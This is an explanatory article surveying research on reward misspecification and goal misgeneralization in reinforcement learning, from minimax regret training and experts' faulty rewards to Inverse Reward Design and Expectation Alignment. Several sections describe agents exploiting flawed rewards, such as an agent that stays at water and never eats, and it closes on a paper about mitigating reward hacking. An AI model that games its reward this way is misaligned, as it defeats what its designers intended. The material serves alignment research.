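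Armstrong and colleagues' algorithm, ACE, compares what it learned about rewards in training with images from 50 new levels, where it receives no reward, and produces two candidate rewards, in this case "get the coin" and "go right". A person looks at one typical high-scoring image for each candidate and picks the correct reward. The agent then trains for another 100,000 steps on the new kind of level with the chosen reward. This raised its success rate from 59.13% to 71.70%. An agent that pursued the average of the two candidates, without asking anyone, reached 65.42%.

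The paper calls the first result a more than fourfold improvement, after subtracting the 55.50% baseline from both scores. It also says the agent needed no new reward information, although a person's choice between two rewards is a small amount of such information. ACE is a proprietary algorithm belonging to the company where Armstrong works, so the result is difficult for others to check. Still, one answer from a person seemed to help the agent considerably.

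### Why a good average is not enough

Designers who suspect that an agent will confuse the coin with the wall can move the coin. Abdel Sadek and colleagues (2025) studied a harder case, in which a few levels in a large training set separate the two goals but nobody knows which ones. They write α for the share of training levels that separate the goals.

One of their environments is a version of the cheese maze, with the cheese usually in the top left corner. The mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese. As an invented example, suppose the cheese is somewhere else in one training level out of a thousand, so α = 0.001. Suppose also, for simplicity, that there is no discounting and that the mouse can always reach the cheese but never runs into it by accident on the way to the corner.

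A policy that always goes to the corner then has an average training return of:

0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 0 = 0.999

The best possible average is 1, and a policy that always follows the wrong goal averages 0.001 less. On each level that distinguishes the two goals, though, it gets 0 instead of a possible 1, so its regret there is 1.

Now add a clumsy policy that always heads for the cheese but fails 1% of the time, whatever the level.

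| Policy | Average return in training | Highest average regret on any one level | Return if the cheese is never in the corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always finds the cheese | 1.000 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always goes to the corner | 0.999 | 1 | 0 |
| Heads for the cheese, fails 1% of the time | 0.990 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Training on average return selects the corner policy over the clumsy one, even though the corner policy fails when the cheese is moved away from the corner. Ranking the policies by their worst-case regret puts the clumsy one first.

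Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this. Training never finds exactly the best policy, so let ε be the shortfall in average return at which it stops, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let α be the share of training levels that separate the two goals. If α is no larger than ε, then some policy that training would accept is optimal for the wrong goal. As in the example, this policy loses nothing on ordinary levels and at most 1 on each level that separates the goals, so its average loss is at most α.

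If a fraction β of deployment levels distinguish the two goals, and the policy falls short by more than C on each of them, its average loss in deployment exceeds βC. The theorem proves only that such a policy exists. Whether training finds it depends on which goals the network learns most easily.

### Training where regret is largest

Their remedy is to change what training aims for. Instead of the highest average return on a fixed mix of levels, it seeks the policy whose regret is smallest on the worst mix:

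minimise over π: max over Λ of G(π; Λ)

Here π is the policy, Λ is a mix of levels, and G is the policy's average regret on that mix. In practice this becomes a contest between the policy and an adversary, a procedure that chooses the training levels.

Suppose the policy always goes to the corner. The adversary estimates the regret on many levels, getting 0 where the cheese is in the corner and 1 where it isn't, so it fills the training set with levels where the cheese is elsewhere. The policy's average return drops from 0.999 to 0, and ordinary reinforcement learning on these levels now rewards it for going to the cheese. As the policy improves, the regret on these levels falls, and the adversary moves on to whichever levels then have the highest regret. Nobody has to specify the wrong goal or identify the levels that distinguish it from the intended one.

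If this process comes within ε of the smallest achievable worst-case regret, the policy's regret is at most ε on any mix of levels, including the mix in deployment. That minimum is zero because a policy that is optimal on every level has no regret. The bound does not depend on the share α, but it assumes the policy can observe the whole level. If the policy can't, some regret may be unavoidable, and the bound becomes looser.

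It might seem simpler to train on the levels with the lowest return. But some mazes have the cheese walled in, so every policy gets 0 there and the mouse can't learn anything from them. An adversary that looked for low returns would choose these mazes, whereas one that looks for regret leaves them alone, since nobody could have done better. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that training for the worst return can itself lead to goal misgeneralization when some levels offer little return to anyone. (The reward stays fixed in all of this, unlike in methods that plan for the worst of several possible rewards.)

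### What happened in the mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two existing ways of building the adversary. The first, prioritised level replay, keeps a store of the levels with the highest regret it has found. At each turn it either samples new levels and measures the policy's regret on them, or trains the policy on stored levels. The second, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to stored levels, such as removing a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. In the main experiments, these edits never moved the cheese relative to the corner or the dish, or changed the number of keys and chests.

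Both methods need the best possible return on a level to calculate regret. One estimator uses the highest return the agent has achieved on that level. The other, the "oracle", calculates the best possible return exactly. For example, if the shortest route to the cheese takes d steps, the best return is γ^(d−1). An exact calculation is feasible in a 13-by-13 maze but wouldn't be in most real tasks.

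They compared these methods with domain randomization, the standard practice of training on levels drawn from a fixed mix. They varied the share α from 0.00001 to 0.1, with 0 and 1 as reference points, and tested the trained policies on levels that distinguish the two goals.

The cheese was usually in the corner during training. Domain randomization produced mice that sought the corner until about 10% of the training levels had the cheese somewhere else. All the regret-based methods were robust at 1%, and some were robust at lower percentages.

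In the second environment the cheese usually lies on a dish, and the wrong goal is to go to the dish. Domain randomization was enough to prevent this from about 1% upwards. The researchers had deliberately made the dish easier to learn by giving the network six copies of its position and only one of the cheese's. This makes the environment a good test of the remedy, but it provides little evidence of how often agents would confuse the two if the dish had not been made easier to learn.

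The third environment was a version of keys and chests. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, while the distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. Domain randomization again needed about 10% of training levels to be distinguishing ones.

The strongest combination, ACCEL with the oracle, was robust in all three environments at every positive share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000. Replay with estimated regret was the least robust. It can only repeat distinguishing levels after sampling them, so it has few to repeat when they are very rare.

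The worst result came from ACCEL with estimated regret in keys and chests, where it did worse than domain randomization, probably because the regret estimates were inaccurate. Suppose an agent could open three chests on some level but has never opened more than one, and opens one again. Its best return so far equals its current return, so the estimated regret is 0, while the true regret is about 2 before discounting. The adversary then discards the level that the agent most needs. Chests are scarce on the distinguishing levels, so an agent seldom gets a high return there by chance, and the estimates are too low on the levels where they matter. ACCEL's greater freedom to reshape the training set seems to have made this worse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues name better regret estimation as an important problem for future work.

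### Where the repair would do harm

The method works only if the agent can train on distinguishing levels. If every training level has the cheese in the corner, replay cannot find any. In a further experiment, ACCEL succeeded even then, but only with edits that could create distinguishing levels, for example by moving the cheese. The designer therefore has to build a simulator in which the relevant feature can vary. That is easy for cheese in a maze, but designers may not think of every feature that matters. A kitchen simulator might contain only apples because its designer never thought of pears. For cases where no distinguishing levels are available before deployment, Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to other approaches, such as agents that recognise an unfamiliar situation and ask an expert what to do.

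The method also relies on the reward being correct on levels that distinguish the two goals, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues concede that rewards may well be wrong in such rare cases. This is a serious limit, because designers check rewards mainly against the situations they expect, while the adversary searches for situations where the policy falls furthest short, as measured by the reward as written.

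Suppose a user wants any fruit, but the designer's written reward counts only apples, and the network happens to learn to fetch whichever fruit is nearest. By luck, the robot does what the user wants. Minimax regret training in a simulator that includes pears would remove this behavior. On a counter where a pear is nearer than an apple and the robot can bring only one fruit, it brings the pear and earns 0 instead of 1. Its regret is 1, so the adversary fills the training set with such counters until the robot always brings the apple. If movement carries a small penalty, fetching a pear from a counter with only pears also has some regret, and further training would remove that habit too. The robot would then have almost no regret under the written reward, but it would leave pears on the counter even though the user wants them.

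## Experts writing a reward by trial and error

The designer of a kitchen robot's reward may overlook some foods, such as pears. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave 30 experts an easier task. The instructions stated what the agent should achieve, and a graph showed how well it was doing, but more than half of the experts still submitted a misspecified reward.

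The task, Hungry Thirsty, takes place on a small grid with food in one corner, water in another and walls that block some moves. The agent has 200 steps, and on each it can move, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. After a drink, it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again on each step. The task metric, which serves as the desired reward R′, is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry.

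A designer writes the training reward as four numbers, one each for being hungry and thirsty, hungry but not thirsty, fed but thirsty, and fed and not thirsty. The metric itself is [0, 0, 1, 1]. Designers often avoid such sparse rewards because an untrained agent seldom earns anything and learns slowly. Instead, they use shaping, which adds rewards for useful intermediate steps, such as drinking.

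### Rewards that suit one learner

Booth and colleagues first tested 5,196 rewards without any human designers. They trained ten agents on each with Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimated returns, and ranked the rewards by how many fed steps the agents accumulated. Then they changed one setting and ranked them again.

The rankings had little in common. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the correlation between the rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 was 0.07. Changing the learning rate, which sets how far each new experience shifts the estimates, gave a correlation of 0.11. For 107 rewards that the experts had written, the correlations between rankings from four learning algorithms were between −0.08 and 0.25.

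Some of this disorder is noise, since an average over ten training runs is unreliable. With the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], agents trained with the DDQN algorithm accumulated 232,055 fed steps over 5,000 attempts at the task, while those trained with A2C accumulated only 107. When the researchers repeated the training 30 times, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The gap was still large, but about half its original size.

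Booth and colleagues call a reward overfit if it does well with the learner its designer used but worse than some alternative across a wider range of learners. An overfit reward isn't necessarily misspecified. Changing the algorithm or learning rate doesn't change which policy is best, so a reward that fails with A2C may just be hard for A2C to learn from. But the discount factor is part of the return, so changing it can change the best policy. The same four reward values can therefore be correct with a discount factor of 0.8 and misspecified with one of 0.99.

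The top reward at a discount factor of 0.99 was [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5]. It equals the metric multiplied by 0.55, minus 0.05 per step, so it ranks all 200-step runs in the same order as the metric. In 1,000 further trials at discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8, it did at least as well as the rewards that had originally ranked first at those values. However, it did clearly worse than another reward at a higher learning rate.

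### What the experts submitted

The 30 participants, 17 of them PhD students, had researched, used or studied reinforcement learning. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. They had to train at least three agents. They could watch the agents and see graphs of the metric and of the return under their own reward. The designers of the ten agents that scored best on the metric would get a $10 bonus.

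To check the submitted rewards, the researchers computed the best policy for each one by value iteration, which uses the environment's rules instead of an agent's experience. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards gave a policy as good as the one computed from the metric itself, but only 14 did when food and water were as far apart as possible. The other 16 (53%) were misspecified for the task as a whole.

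The paper also reports that 68% of experts (15 of 22) overfit their rewards. This excludes people who tried only one reward or whose final reward failed even in the easy layouts. An expert counted as overfitting if one of their earlier rewards beat their final one by 20,000 fed steps over 5,000 runs, with any one of three standard algorithms. That is four steps per run, a low threshold for such noisy results. Averaging over the three algorithms instead gives 11 of 24.

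In one dramatic case, a participant dropped a reward that earned 138,092 fed steps with DDQN for one that earned 1,031. Such cases are less worrying than the 53% result, because the bonus depended on performance with the algorithm the participant chose, so tuning the reward to that algorithm was sensible.

Booth and colleagues asked participants whether their agent met their expectations but don't report how many said it did, so the best evidence of how participants judged their work is what they said while doing it. Half pointed out an error in a reward at least once before changing it. Most (83%) set reward values by judging how good each state was, giving the best state the highest reward and the worst the lowest. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. Almost all (97%) shaped their rewards, although every available algorithm could learn from the metric itself.

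### Why a well-behaved agent was misleading

One participant submitted the rewards [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0] for the four states. These values seem to rank the states reasonably, but an agent can stay hungry and still collect 0.5 per step by standing at the water and drinking whenever it gets thirsty.

Whether that pays better than eating depends on the distance to the food. In the smaller grid, food and water are 3 steps apart at best and 9 at worst. Suppose the agent walks to the food, eats until it is thirsty and returns to drink, turning back early if thirst strikes on the way. Ignoring discounting and the end of the run, the averages are roughly:

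| | Food 3 steps away | Food 9 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Reward per step, going back and forth | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Reward per step, staying at the water | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Share of steps fed, going back and forth | 53% | 23% |
| Share of steps fed, staying at the water | 0% | 0% |

The written reward and the metric both favour going to eat when the food is nearby, but when it is far away, the reward favours staying at the water, where the agent never eats. The researchers found the same difference in their own computation. The same participant had said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty "is not the way to go", because the agent would accumulate it at the water.

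Each training run placed the food and water at random and left them there, so it tested the reward on one learner in one layout, although the reward had to work in all twelve. A third of the layouts put the food and water in opposite corners, and someone who trained a reward three times had a 30% chance of never seeing such a layout. Participants also kept changing their rewards, so the final version may have had only one or two tests. If the agent happened to learn in an easy layout, the graph of the metric would rise and the designer would have no reason to change anything.

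Even a bad result is hard to interpret. An agent that stays at the water may only be undertrained, like the one that fell into pits in Jueng's grid. A designer who assumes it is undertrained will change the algorithm rather than the reward.

This way of testing is common outside the experiment. Booth and colleagues separately surveyed 24 practitioners, and 22 had refined their latest reward by trial and error. Eighteen had judged it by watching a trained agent and 15 by plotting a performance metric. Only two had scored example runs with the reward, which doesn't require training an agent.

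### Comparing the reward's ranking with a person's

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned that neglected check into a number, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person looks at pairs of runs and says which is better in each. The designer then works out which run in each pair has the higher return under the written reward, and measures the agreement:

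σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs on which the person's ranking and the reward's ranking agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X₀ is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number that tie only in the person's ranking. The result ranges from −1 (opposite rankings) to 1 (full agreement).

The paper's example is a self-driving car whose reward is 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that crashes on one trip in ten has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is higher than the 0 for a parked car. Suppose a person would rather leave the car parked, but their preferences match the reward's ranking in the other five of the six comparisons. The coefficient is then (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. To fix the disagreement, the designer would have to set the reward for a crash below −90.

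Learning this doesn't require training a policy or having the person express their wishes as a reward. But someone has to know which situations to include, because the faulty Hungry Thirsty reward could score a perfect 1 on pairs of runs from easy layouts.

In a study, 11 practitioners chose between ready-made rewards for Hungry Thirsty. With access to the coefficient, they picked rewards that trained good policies 41% more often. Nine of them preferred having it.

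In January 2026, Muslimani, Du and colleagues reported a harder test in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. They asked another 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, in which a simulated spacecraft has to land between two flags. One of the researchers, acting as the domain expert, had judged 148 pairs of video clips, and participants saw 15 of those pairs. All participants could see the returns that their weights gave to both runs in a pair, but only six also saw the coefficient.

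Agents trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five (p = 0.042, one-sided). Participants with the coefficient also reported a 30% lower workload. But the groups were tiny, and the control group's standard error was also 20 points. With five people, that is possible only if one reward worked almost every time and the other four almost never. A second reward that worked as well would have doubled the group's average.

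The coefficient didn't save much labour, as participants adjusted their weights 44 times on average with it and 50 times without. Muslimani and colleagues also assume that the eight features are enough to express what the expert wants. If the expert cares about something the features leave out, no choice of weights can make the reward account for it.

### Asking about runs that never happened

Real runs, particularly bad ones, can be expensive or dangerous to collect. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, September 2026) proposed a method called EARS that doesn't need them. Two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, discuss the task and agree on a few measurable features. For a pandemic policy, these might include the number of critical patients and the strictness of the lockdown. The models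 also guess a plausible range for each feature's total over a run.

EARS then generates hypothetical runs by drawing random totals from these ranges. It searches for a pair of runs on which the rewards that fit the expert's earlier answers disagree most, and the expert picks the better run. The two runs differ in at most two features so that they are easier to compare. EARS learns a weight for each feature from the expert's answers.

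In Hungry Thirsty, such a question might be whether an agent that goes 180 steps without thirst but never eats does better than one that is fed for 45 steps. The designer's answer would reveal that the reward is faulty, even if the designer had never seen a layout with food and water in opposite corners.

The researchers tested EARS in simulators for lockdown rules, insulin doses and traffic, each with two known rewards to recover. They scored the results with the alignment coefficient on 500 real runs. For one of the insulin rewards, a language model that wrote the reward directly from a realistic description of the goals scored 0.27. EARS scored 0.85 when a language model answered its questions using the same description. The direct method still scored only 0.21 when given a far more detailed description made from the code of the true reward. But on one traffic reward with the realistic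 description, EARS scored below the direct method, which scored only 0.27. All scores are averages over three attempts.

In other experiments the answers came from the true reward instead of a language model, and EARS again did well. But the true reward can't score invented runs, so the researchers fitted a version that could, using the same 500 runs on which they later measured success. This probably inflated EARS's results. The results with a language model don't have that problem.

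No person has yet answered the questions EARS generates. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge that people may struggle to compare runs that could never physically happen. People would also have to know how they would trade one feature against another, and the list of features has to include every one that matters. If the list leaves out the kind of fruit, for example, none of the questions will be about pears.

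### Grading explanations by the repairs they lead to

A designer who knows that an agent is misbehaving still has to find out why, and ordinary users are poor at naming the cause of a robot's error. Many tools claim to help by explaining an agent's decisions. In August 2026, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, proposed to compare these tools by giving them to a language-model coding agent, along with a deliberately broken reinforcement learning agent to repair. The score is the share of lost performance that the repair recovers:

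score = (after repair − broken) / (undamaged − broken)

The result is limited to between 0 and 1. The researchers plan at least six attempts for each combination of fault and tool. They will compare each tool with having no tool and with telling the coding agent what the fault is.

Several of the planned faults are in the reward. In one 6-by-6 grid, a large treasure is worth 10, a small one 1 and a pit −5. One fault cuts the large treasure's reward to 1.5, so staying near small treasures can yield more reward than crossing the grid for the large one. Another clips the rewards, so large and small treasures are worth the same. A tool that breaks down the return by source might show that nearly all of it comes from small treasures.

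The benchmark has no results yet. Rachum and colleagues predict that at least one tool will make repairs worse for at least one fault, by presenting a real symptom as if it were the cause.

In their test, the coding agent also has access to scoring tools, and the researchers know how well the undamaged agent performs. Most designers lack these advantages. Someone reading a real system's code might find a treasure worth 1.5, but couldn't tell that this was a fault without knowing how much the user values large treasures.

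## A robot that meets terrain its designer did not foresee

A robot can guard against hazards its designer did not foresee by treating its reward as uncertain in situations she never considered. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method for this and illustrated it with an example about lava.

Alice, an engineer, is building a robot that drives to a target. She expects it to meet lawns and dirt paths, so she writes a reward for reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass where possible. Once deployed, the robot comes to lava. The reward has no penalty for lava, and the shortest route goes through it, so the robot drives in.

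The reward was fine for the maps Alice had in mind, which had no lava. On such maps, a reward that penalises lava leads to the same behaviour as one that ignores it, so Alice's leaving lava out of the reward is no evidence that she doesn't mind it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the written reward as an observation about the desired one and interpret it in light of the maps the designer wrote it for.

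### From the written reward to the desired one

They assume that a reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of grass cells on a path. A path ξ with features φ(ξ) earns wᵀφ(ξ), where w is the list of weights. Alice wrote the weights w̃ for the training environment M̃, and the weights she really wants are w\*. The probability that she would write w̃ is then:

P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · E[w\*ᵀφ(ξ)])

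The average is over the paths that a robot following w̃ would take in M̃. A designer is therefore more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour that she likes on the training maps. The number β measures how reliably she chooses such a reward. At β = 0 she picks at random, and at a high β she nearly always picks one of the best.

Bayes' rule turns this into a posterior, the probability of each possible desired reward given the written one:

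P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β wᵀφ̃) / Z̃(w)

P(w) is the prior probability of the weights w, and φ̃ is the average of the features that the written reward produces on the training maps. Z̃(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward that Alice could have written. Without it, the calculation would favour any w that gives every path a high reward. If some w gave every path 100 extra points, both the numerator and Z̃(w) would grow by a factor of e^(100β), which would cancel.

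In an invented example, the training map has a shortcut across four cells of grass and a detour over dirt that takes two more steps. Each step has a reward of −1. Alice's reward sends the robot on the detour. The prior gives equal probability to grass weights of 0, −1 and −5, which make the shortcut worth 2 more, 2 less and 18 less than the detour. If β is 1 and half of the rewards Alice could have written lead to each route, the probability that she writes one leading to the detour is 12%, 88% and almost 100% for the three weights. Their posterior probabilities are therefore 6%, 44% and 50%. The robot can infer that Alice probably dislikes grass, but not how much.

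No path on the training map crosses lava, so every lava weight fits Alice's choice equally well, and the posterior for lava is the same as the prior.

### Why the posterior is hard to compute

Z̃(w) is a sum over all the rewards Alice could have written, and there may be infinitely many. Computing each term requires solving a planning problem to find how a robot would behave under that reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations.

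One draws a limited sample of rewards, solves the planning problem for each and adds up only the terms for those rewards. It helped to include the candidate w in the sample.

The other replaces the sum over rewards with a sum over paths. This turns the problem into learning a reward from demonstrations, for which methods already existed. The robot works out how it would behave on the training map under the written reward, then infers a reward as if an expert had demonstrated that behaviour β times. The better the designer is assumed to be, the larger β is.

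### One decision at the edge of the lava

The posterior still doesn't determine a route. For example, a short path might save 3 units compared with the detour but cross 2 lava cells, while the posterior allows lava weights of +1, 0 and −10.

| Lava weight | Value of the short path compared with the detour |
|---|---|
| +1 | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| 0 | 3 + 0 = 3 |
| −10 | 3 − 20 = −17 |

A planner that maximised the expected reward would act as if the average weight were certain. If −10 had a probability of 10% and the other two weights were equally likely, the short path's expected reward would be 1.9 higher than the detour's, so the robot would cross the lava. It would take the detour only if the probability of −10 were above about 19%.

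To make the robot more cautious, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had it choose the path with the best worst case. The short path could turn out 17 units worse than the detour, so the robot takes the detour, however unlikely the weight of −10 is. In practice, the planner uses only a sample of weights from the posterior. If the −10 has a probability of 1%, a sample of 100 will miss it 37% of the time.

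Worst-case planning also depends on which path has a value of zero. In the table, that path is the detour. If it were the short path instead, the detour would be worth −5, −3 or +17. The detour's worst case would be −5, which is below zero, so the robot would cross the lava.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noticed this problem and compared three reference points. The first is the robot's starting state, which tends to make the robot stay where it is when it is very uncertain. The second is the average of the features from the training maps, and the third is roughly the total reward available across all paths. The training average worked best in their preliminary tests. It includes no lava, so crossing lava counts as the risky choice. The researchers expect the best reference point to vary with the situation.

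The planner can compute the worst case over a whole path or separately at each step. For example, a path might cross one cell of lava and one of ice, with one sampled reward giving lava −10 and ice +10, and another giving the reverse. Over the whole path, both rewards total 0. Step by step, the planner takes the worse value for each cell, which gives −20. This is more pessimistic than any single reward in the sample, but it was much more reliable in the tests, probably because the sample only needs some reward that penalizes each type of terrain enough, rather than one that penalizes them all enough.

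### What happened in Lavaland

The experiments used grid maps called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. The researchers compared a robot that used inverse reward design with one that followed the written reward literally, and measured the share of runs in which each touched lava.

In the simplest version, the robot could recognise lava, but the written reward gave it an arbitrary weight. In another, the robot had two terrain sensors that always agreed in training. On the test maps, one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. A robot that followed a reward based on the first sensor would head for the lava. The training maps gave no reason to trust one sensor over the other, so the cautious robot went to a target on which both agreed. Inverse reward design reduced contact with lava in both versions.

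In the harder versions, the robot had no lava sensor. It received 50 numbers for each cell, and their distribution depended on the terrain. In one version, the researchers fitted a reward directly to these numbers, using 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target cells. The robot still avoided lava, because rewards that implicitly penalised lava fitted the training maps as well as the written reward did. In the other version, a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target. All methods did worse in this version, because a map has many lava cells and the classifier was likely to mistake at least one of them for a target.

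These results are encouraging for a method given no prior information about lava, but the score measures only whether the robot avoided it. A robot that never moved would have scored perfectly, and the researchers don't report how often the robot reached the target or how long its detours were. The experiments also don't test whether real designers make mistakes in the way the formula assumes, because no person designed a reward. In the simpler versions, the researchers drew the written reward at random.

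### The price of avoiding everything new

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold just as it avoids lava. In the decision above, the detour wastes 3 units if lava is neutral and 5 if Alice likes it.

The fruit robot's training scenes contained no pears, so its posterior for the value of pears is the same as its prior. If the prior allows that the user might dislike pears, a worst-case planner leaves them on the counter, just as the original robot did. But inverse reward design adds a record that the value of pears is unknown, which gives the robot a reason to ask.

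If the three lava weights are equally likely, a robot that asks Alice for the right one before choosing a route gains 5, 3 or 0 units over always taking the detour, or about 2.7 on average. Asking is worthwhile if it burdens Alice by less than that. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected such questions to be the key to handling misspecified rewards. Active inverse reward design, a later extension summarised in *risk averse batch active inverse reward design*, asks a series of them to narrow the posterior.

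The rewards are also limited to weighted sums of the features. If the features were the red, green and blue values of each cell, probably no weighted sum would come close to what Alice wants, and inference could not recover it.

### A user who is wrong about the environment

Inverse reward design assumes that a desired reward exists and that the robot's task is to find it. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, argue that such a reward may not exist when the user has mistaken beliefs about the environment. They start instead from what the user expects the robot to do.

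An *expectation* constrains how often the robot should visit a set of states, with later visits discounted. It consists of the set of states, a relation such as = or >, and a number between 0 and 1. For example, "never touch lava" is ({lava}, =, 0), and "reach the target" is ({target}, >, 0). A user's expectations together form the *expectation set*.

A reward is *human-sufficient* if, in the environment as the user pictures it, every policy the user thinks the robot might choose under that reward would meet all the expectations. The user would accept such a reward.

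A human-sufficient reward is *misspecified* if, in the environment as it really is, at least one of its optimal policies breaks an expectation.

These definitions do not use a desired reward R′ or distinguish degrees of failure. A robot that touches lava once violates the expectation just as one that stays in it does, although the first robot might have much less regret under the usual definition.

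Mechergui and Sreedharan then prove that in some cases no reward is both acceptable to the user and correct. Their example is a robot with two switches, one leading to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one. The user wants the safe state and believes the left switch leads there, but the right switch does.

In the paper's formal setting, a reward attaches to taking an action in a state, and the robot can't act once it reaches an end state. The reward can therefore depend only on which switch the robot presses. The user will accept only a reward that favours the left switch, because they would expect a robot with any other reward to end up in the unsafe state, or at least risk it. But a robot with the reward they accept presses the left switch and ends up in the unsafe state. A reward for pressing the right switch would work, but the user would reject it as a mistake. Mechergui and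 Sreedharan conclude that it makes no sense to speak of a single true reward, and that this rules out methods such as inverse reward design.

The theorem is correct, but it covers fewer cases than that conclusion does. If a reward could attach to the end state, the user could offer one point for ending up safe. The user would accept this reward, and a robot that knew what the switches did would press the right one. Most people would presumably state their wish this way. In the paper's experiments, rewards attach only to states, so the two-switch proof doesn't cover them, though a more complicated example might.

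Inverse reward design could also help here. Its training environment M̃ could be the one the user imagines, where pressing left and ending up safe always go together, like the two sensors in Lavaland. A written reward for pressing left would then be evidence for both, so the posterior would leave open which one the user cares about, and the robot could ask. The objection is stronger against a method that infers a single reward and optimises it.

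### Looking for expectations instead of a reward

Mechergui and Sreedharan's method infers the designer's expectations from the written reward. It covers the case where each expectation is that the robot will visit a certain state or that it never will. The method uses linear programs, which are problems of maximizing or minimizing a weighted sum under linear constraints. Standard software solves them quickly.

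The variables are x(s, a), the discounted frequency with which the robot takes action a in state s. They have to satisfy:

Σₐ x(s, a) = δ(s, s₀) + γ Σ x(s′, a′) T(s′, a′, s)

On the right side, δ is 1 for the starting state and 0 for all others, and T is the probability of moving from s′ to s after action a′. The equation means the robot can visit a state only by starting there or arriving from somewhere else.

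The first programs use the environment as the user pictures it. For each state, one program finds the optimal policy that visits the state most. If even that policy never visits it, the state goes on a list of those the user may want the robot to avoid. Another program looks for an optimal policy that never visits the state. If there is none, the state goes on a list of those the user may want the robot to visit. Together, the lists cover all of the user's actual expectations, but they also include states that optimal policies visit or miss for no particular reason.

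A last program uses the real environment and looks for a plan that breaks as few of these possible expectations as it can. If it finds a plan that breaks none, the robot follows it. Otherwise the robot asks about the states where the conflict lies: "do I need to avoid s?" or "do I need to visit s′?" Each answer either confirms an expectation or removes it from the list, and the program runs again. (As printed, the constraint for states that the robot should visit also allows plans that never visit them. A linear program can't express "more than zero", so a working version would need some small positive minimum.)

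In the two-switch example, the user's reward and beliefs imply that the safe state may be required and the unsafe state may be forbidden. The right switch satisfies both conditions, so the robot presses it without asking any questions.

Whether the robot avoids the lava depends on how one describes the states. If "standing on lava" is a state that Alice believes can't occur, no optimal policy in her model visits it, so it goes on the list of states to avoid. The robot then takes the detour, however long, because the last program counts broken expectations and ignores distance. It asks about lava only if every route to the target crosses some. It would avoid a pot of gold she hadn't foreseen in the same way. But if a state is just a position on the map, and Alice thinks that position is dirt, her best route may run over it, and the robot would infer that she can't mind it going there.

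### The comparison with inverse reward design

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested their method on five kinds of grid world, such as mazes and puddles, in which the user was wrong about obstacles, doors or terrain. The method asked between 1.4 and 14.25 questions on average, depending on the kind and size of the grid, and took less than five minutes even on the largest grids. An older method, which chooses its questions by minimax regret, didn't solve any of the problems within its 30-minute limit.

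Plans from inverse reward design broke between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average, whereas the new method is guaranteed never to choose a plan that breaks one. But the comparison used a stripped-down version of inverse reward design that, to save time, left out the posterior, which is the core of the method. This version gave a high reward to every state on the list of possible goals and a negative reward to every state on the list of possible hazards, and the robot maximised the total. It had no distribution over rewards, no worst-case planning and no way to ask a question. The results show that it helps to ask about conflicts between expectations instead of trading them off without asking, but they are little evidence of how the original method would have performed.

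The answers came from the known list of expectations, so they were always right. A person might find it hard to answer "do I need to avoid s?" when s is a single grid cell.

### What each method assumes about the user

Both methods need a description of the environment as the user pictured it. In the lava example, someone has to tell the robot that Alice was thinking only of grass and dirt. Mechergui and Sreedharan say that existing work on learning people's beliefs could supply this description, but in their experiments they assume the robot already has it.

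Inverse reward design assumes that the designer understands the training environment and chooses a nearly optimal reward for it, with only random errors. Expectation Alignment lets the user be wrong about the environment, but its main version assumes that they reason perfectly from their beliefs to the robot's behaviour. An appendix relaxes this assumption to allow for users who expect somewhat worse policies.

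The experts who wrote rewards for Hungry Thirsty fit neither assumption well. They knew the environment but often misjudged what behaviour their rewards would produce. Their errors also weren't random, because most of them scored each state by how good it was. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that handling such systematic errors would require a better model of the designer.

The problem is worse for Expectation Alignment, which never asks the user a question when the user's picture of the environment is correct. Any optimal policy for the written reward visits all the states that every optimal policy visits and avoids all those that none visits, so it violates no possible expectation. For example, the participant whose reward made it optimal to stand at the water when the food was far away would get no question. No optimal policy in that layout ever eats, so the method would list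 being fed among the states to avoid. Staying at the water would then meet every listed expectation, and the agent would go hungry.

### Worst cases without a model of the designer

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, plan for the worst case without modelling how the designer chose the reward. They take an existing policy for the task as a reference and assume only that the desired reward has a known correlation r with the written reward on the states and actions this policy visits. The agent then maximises its lowest return across all rewards with this correlation.

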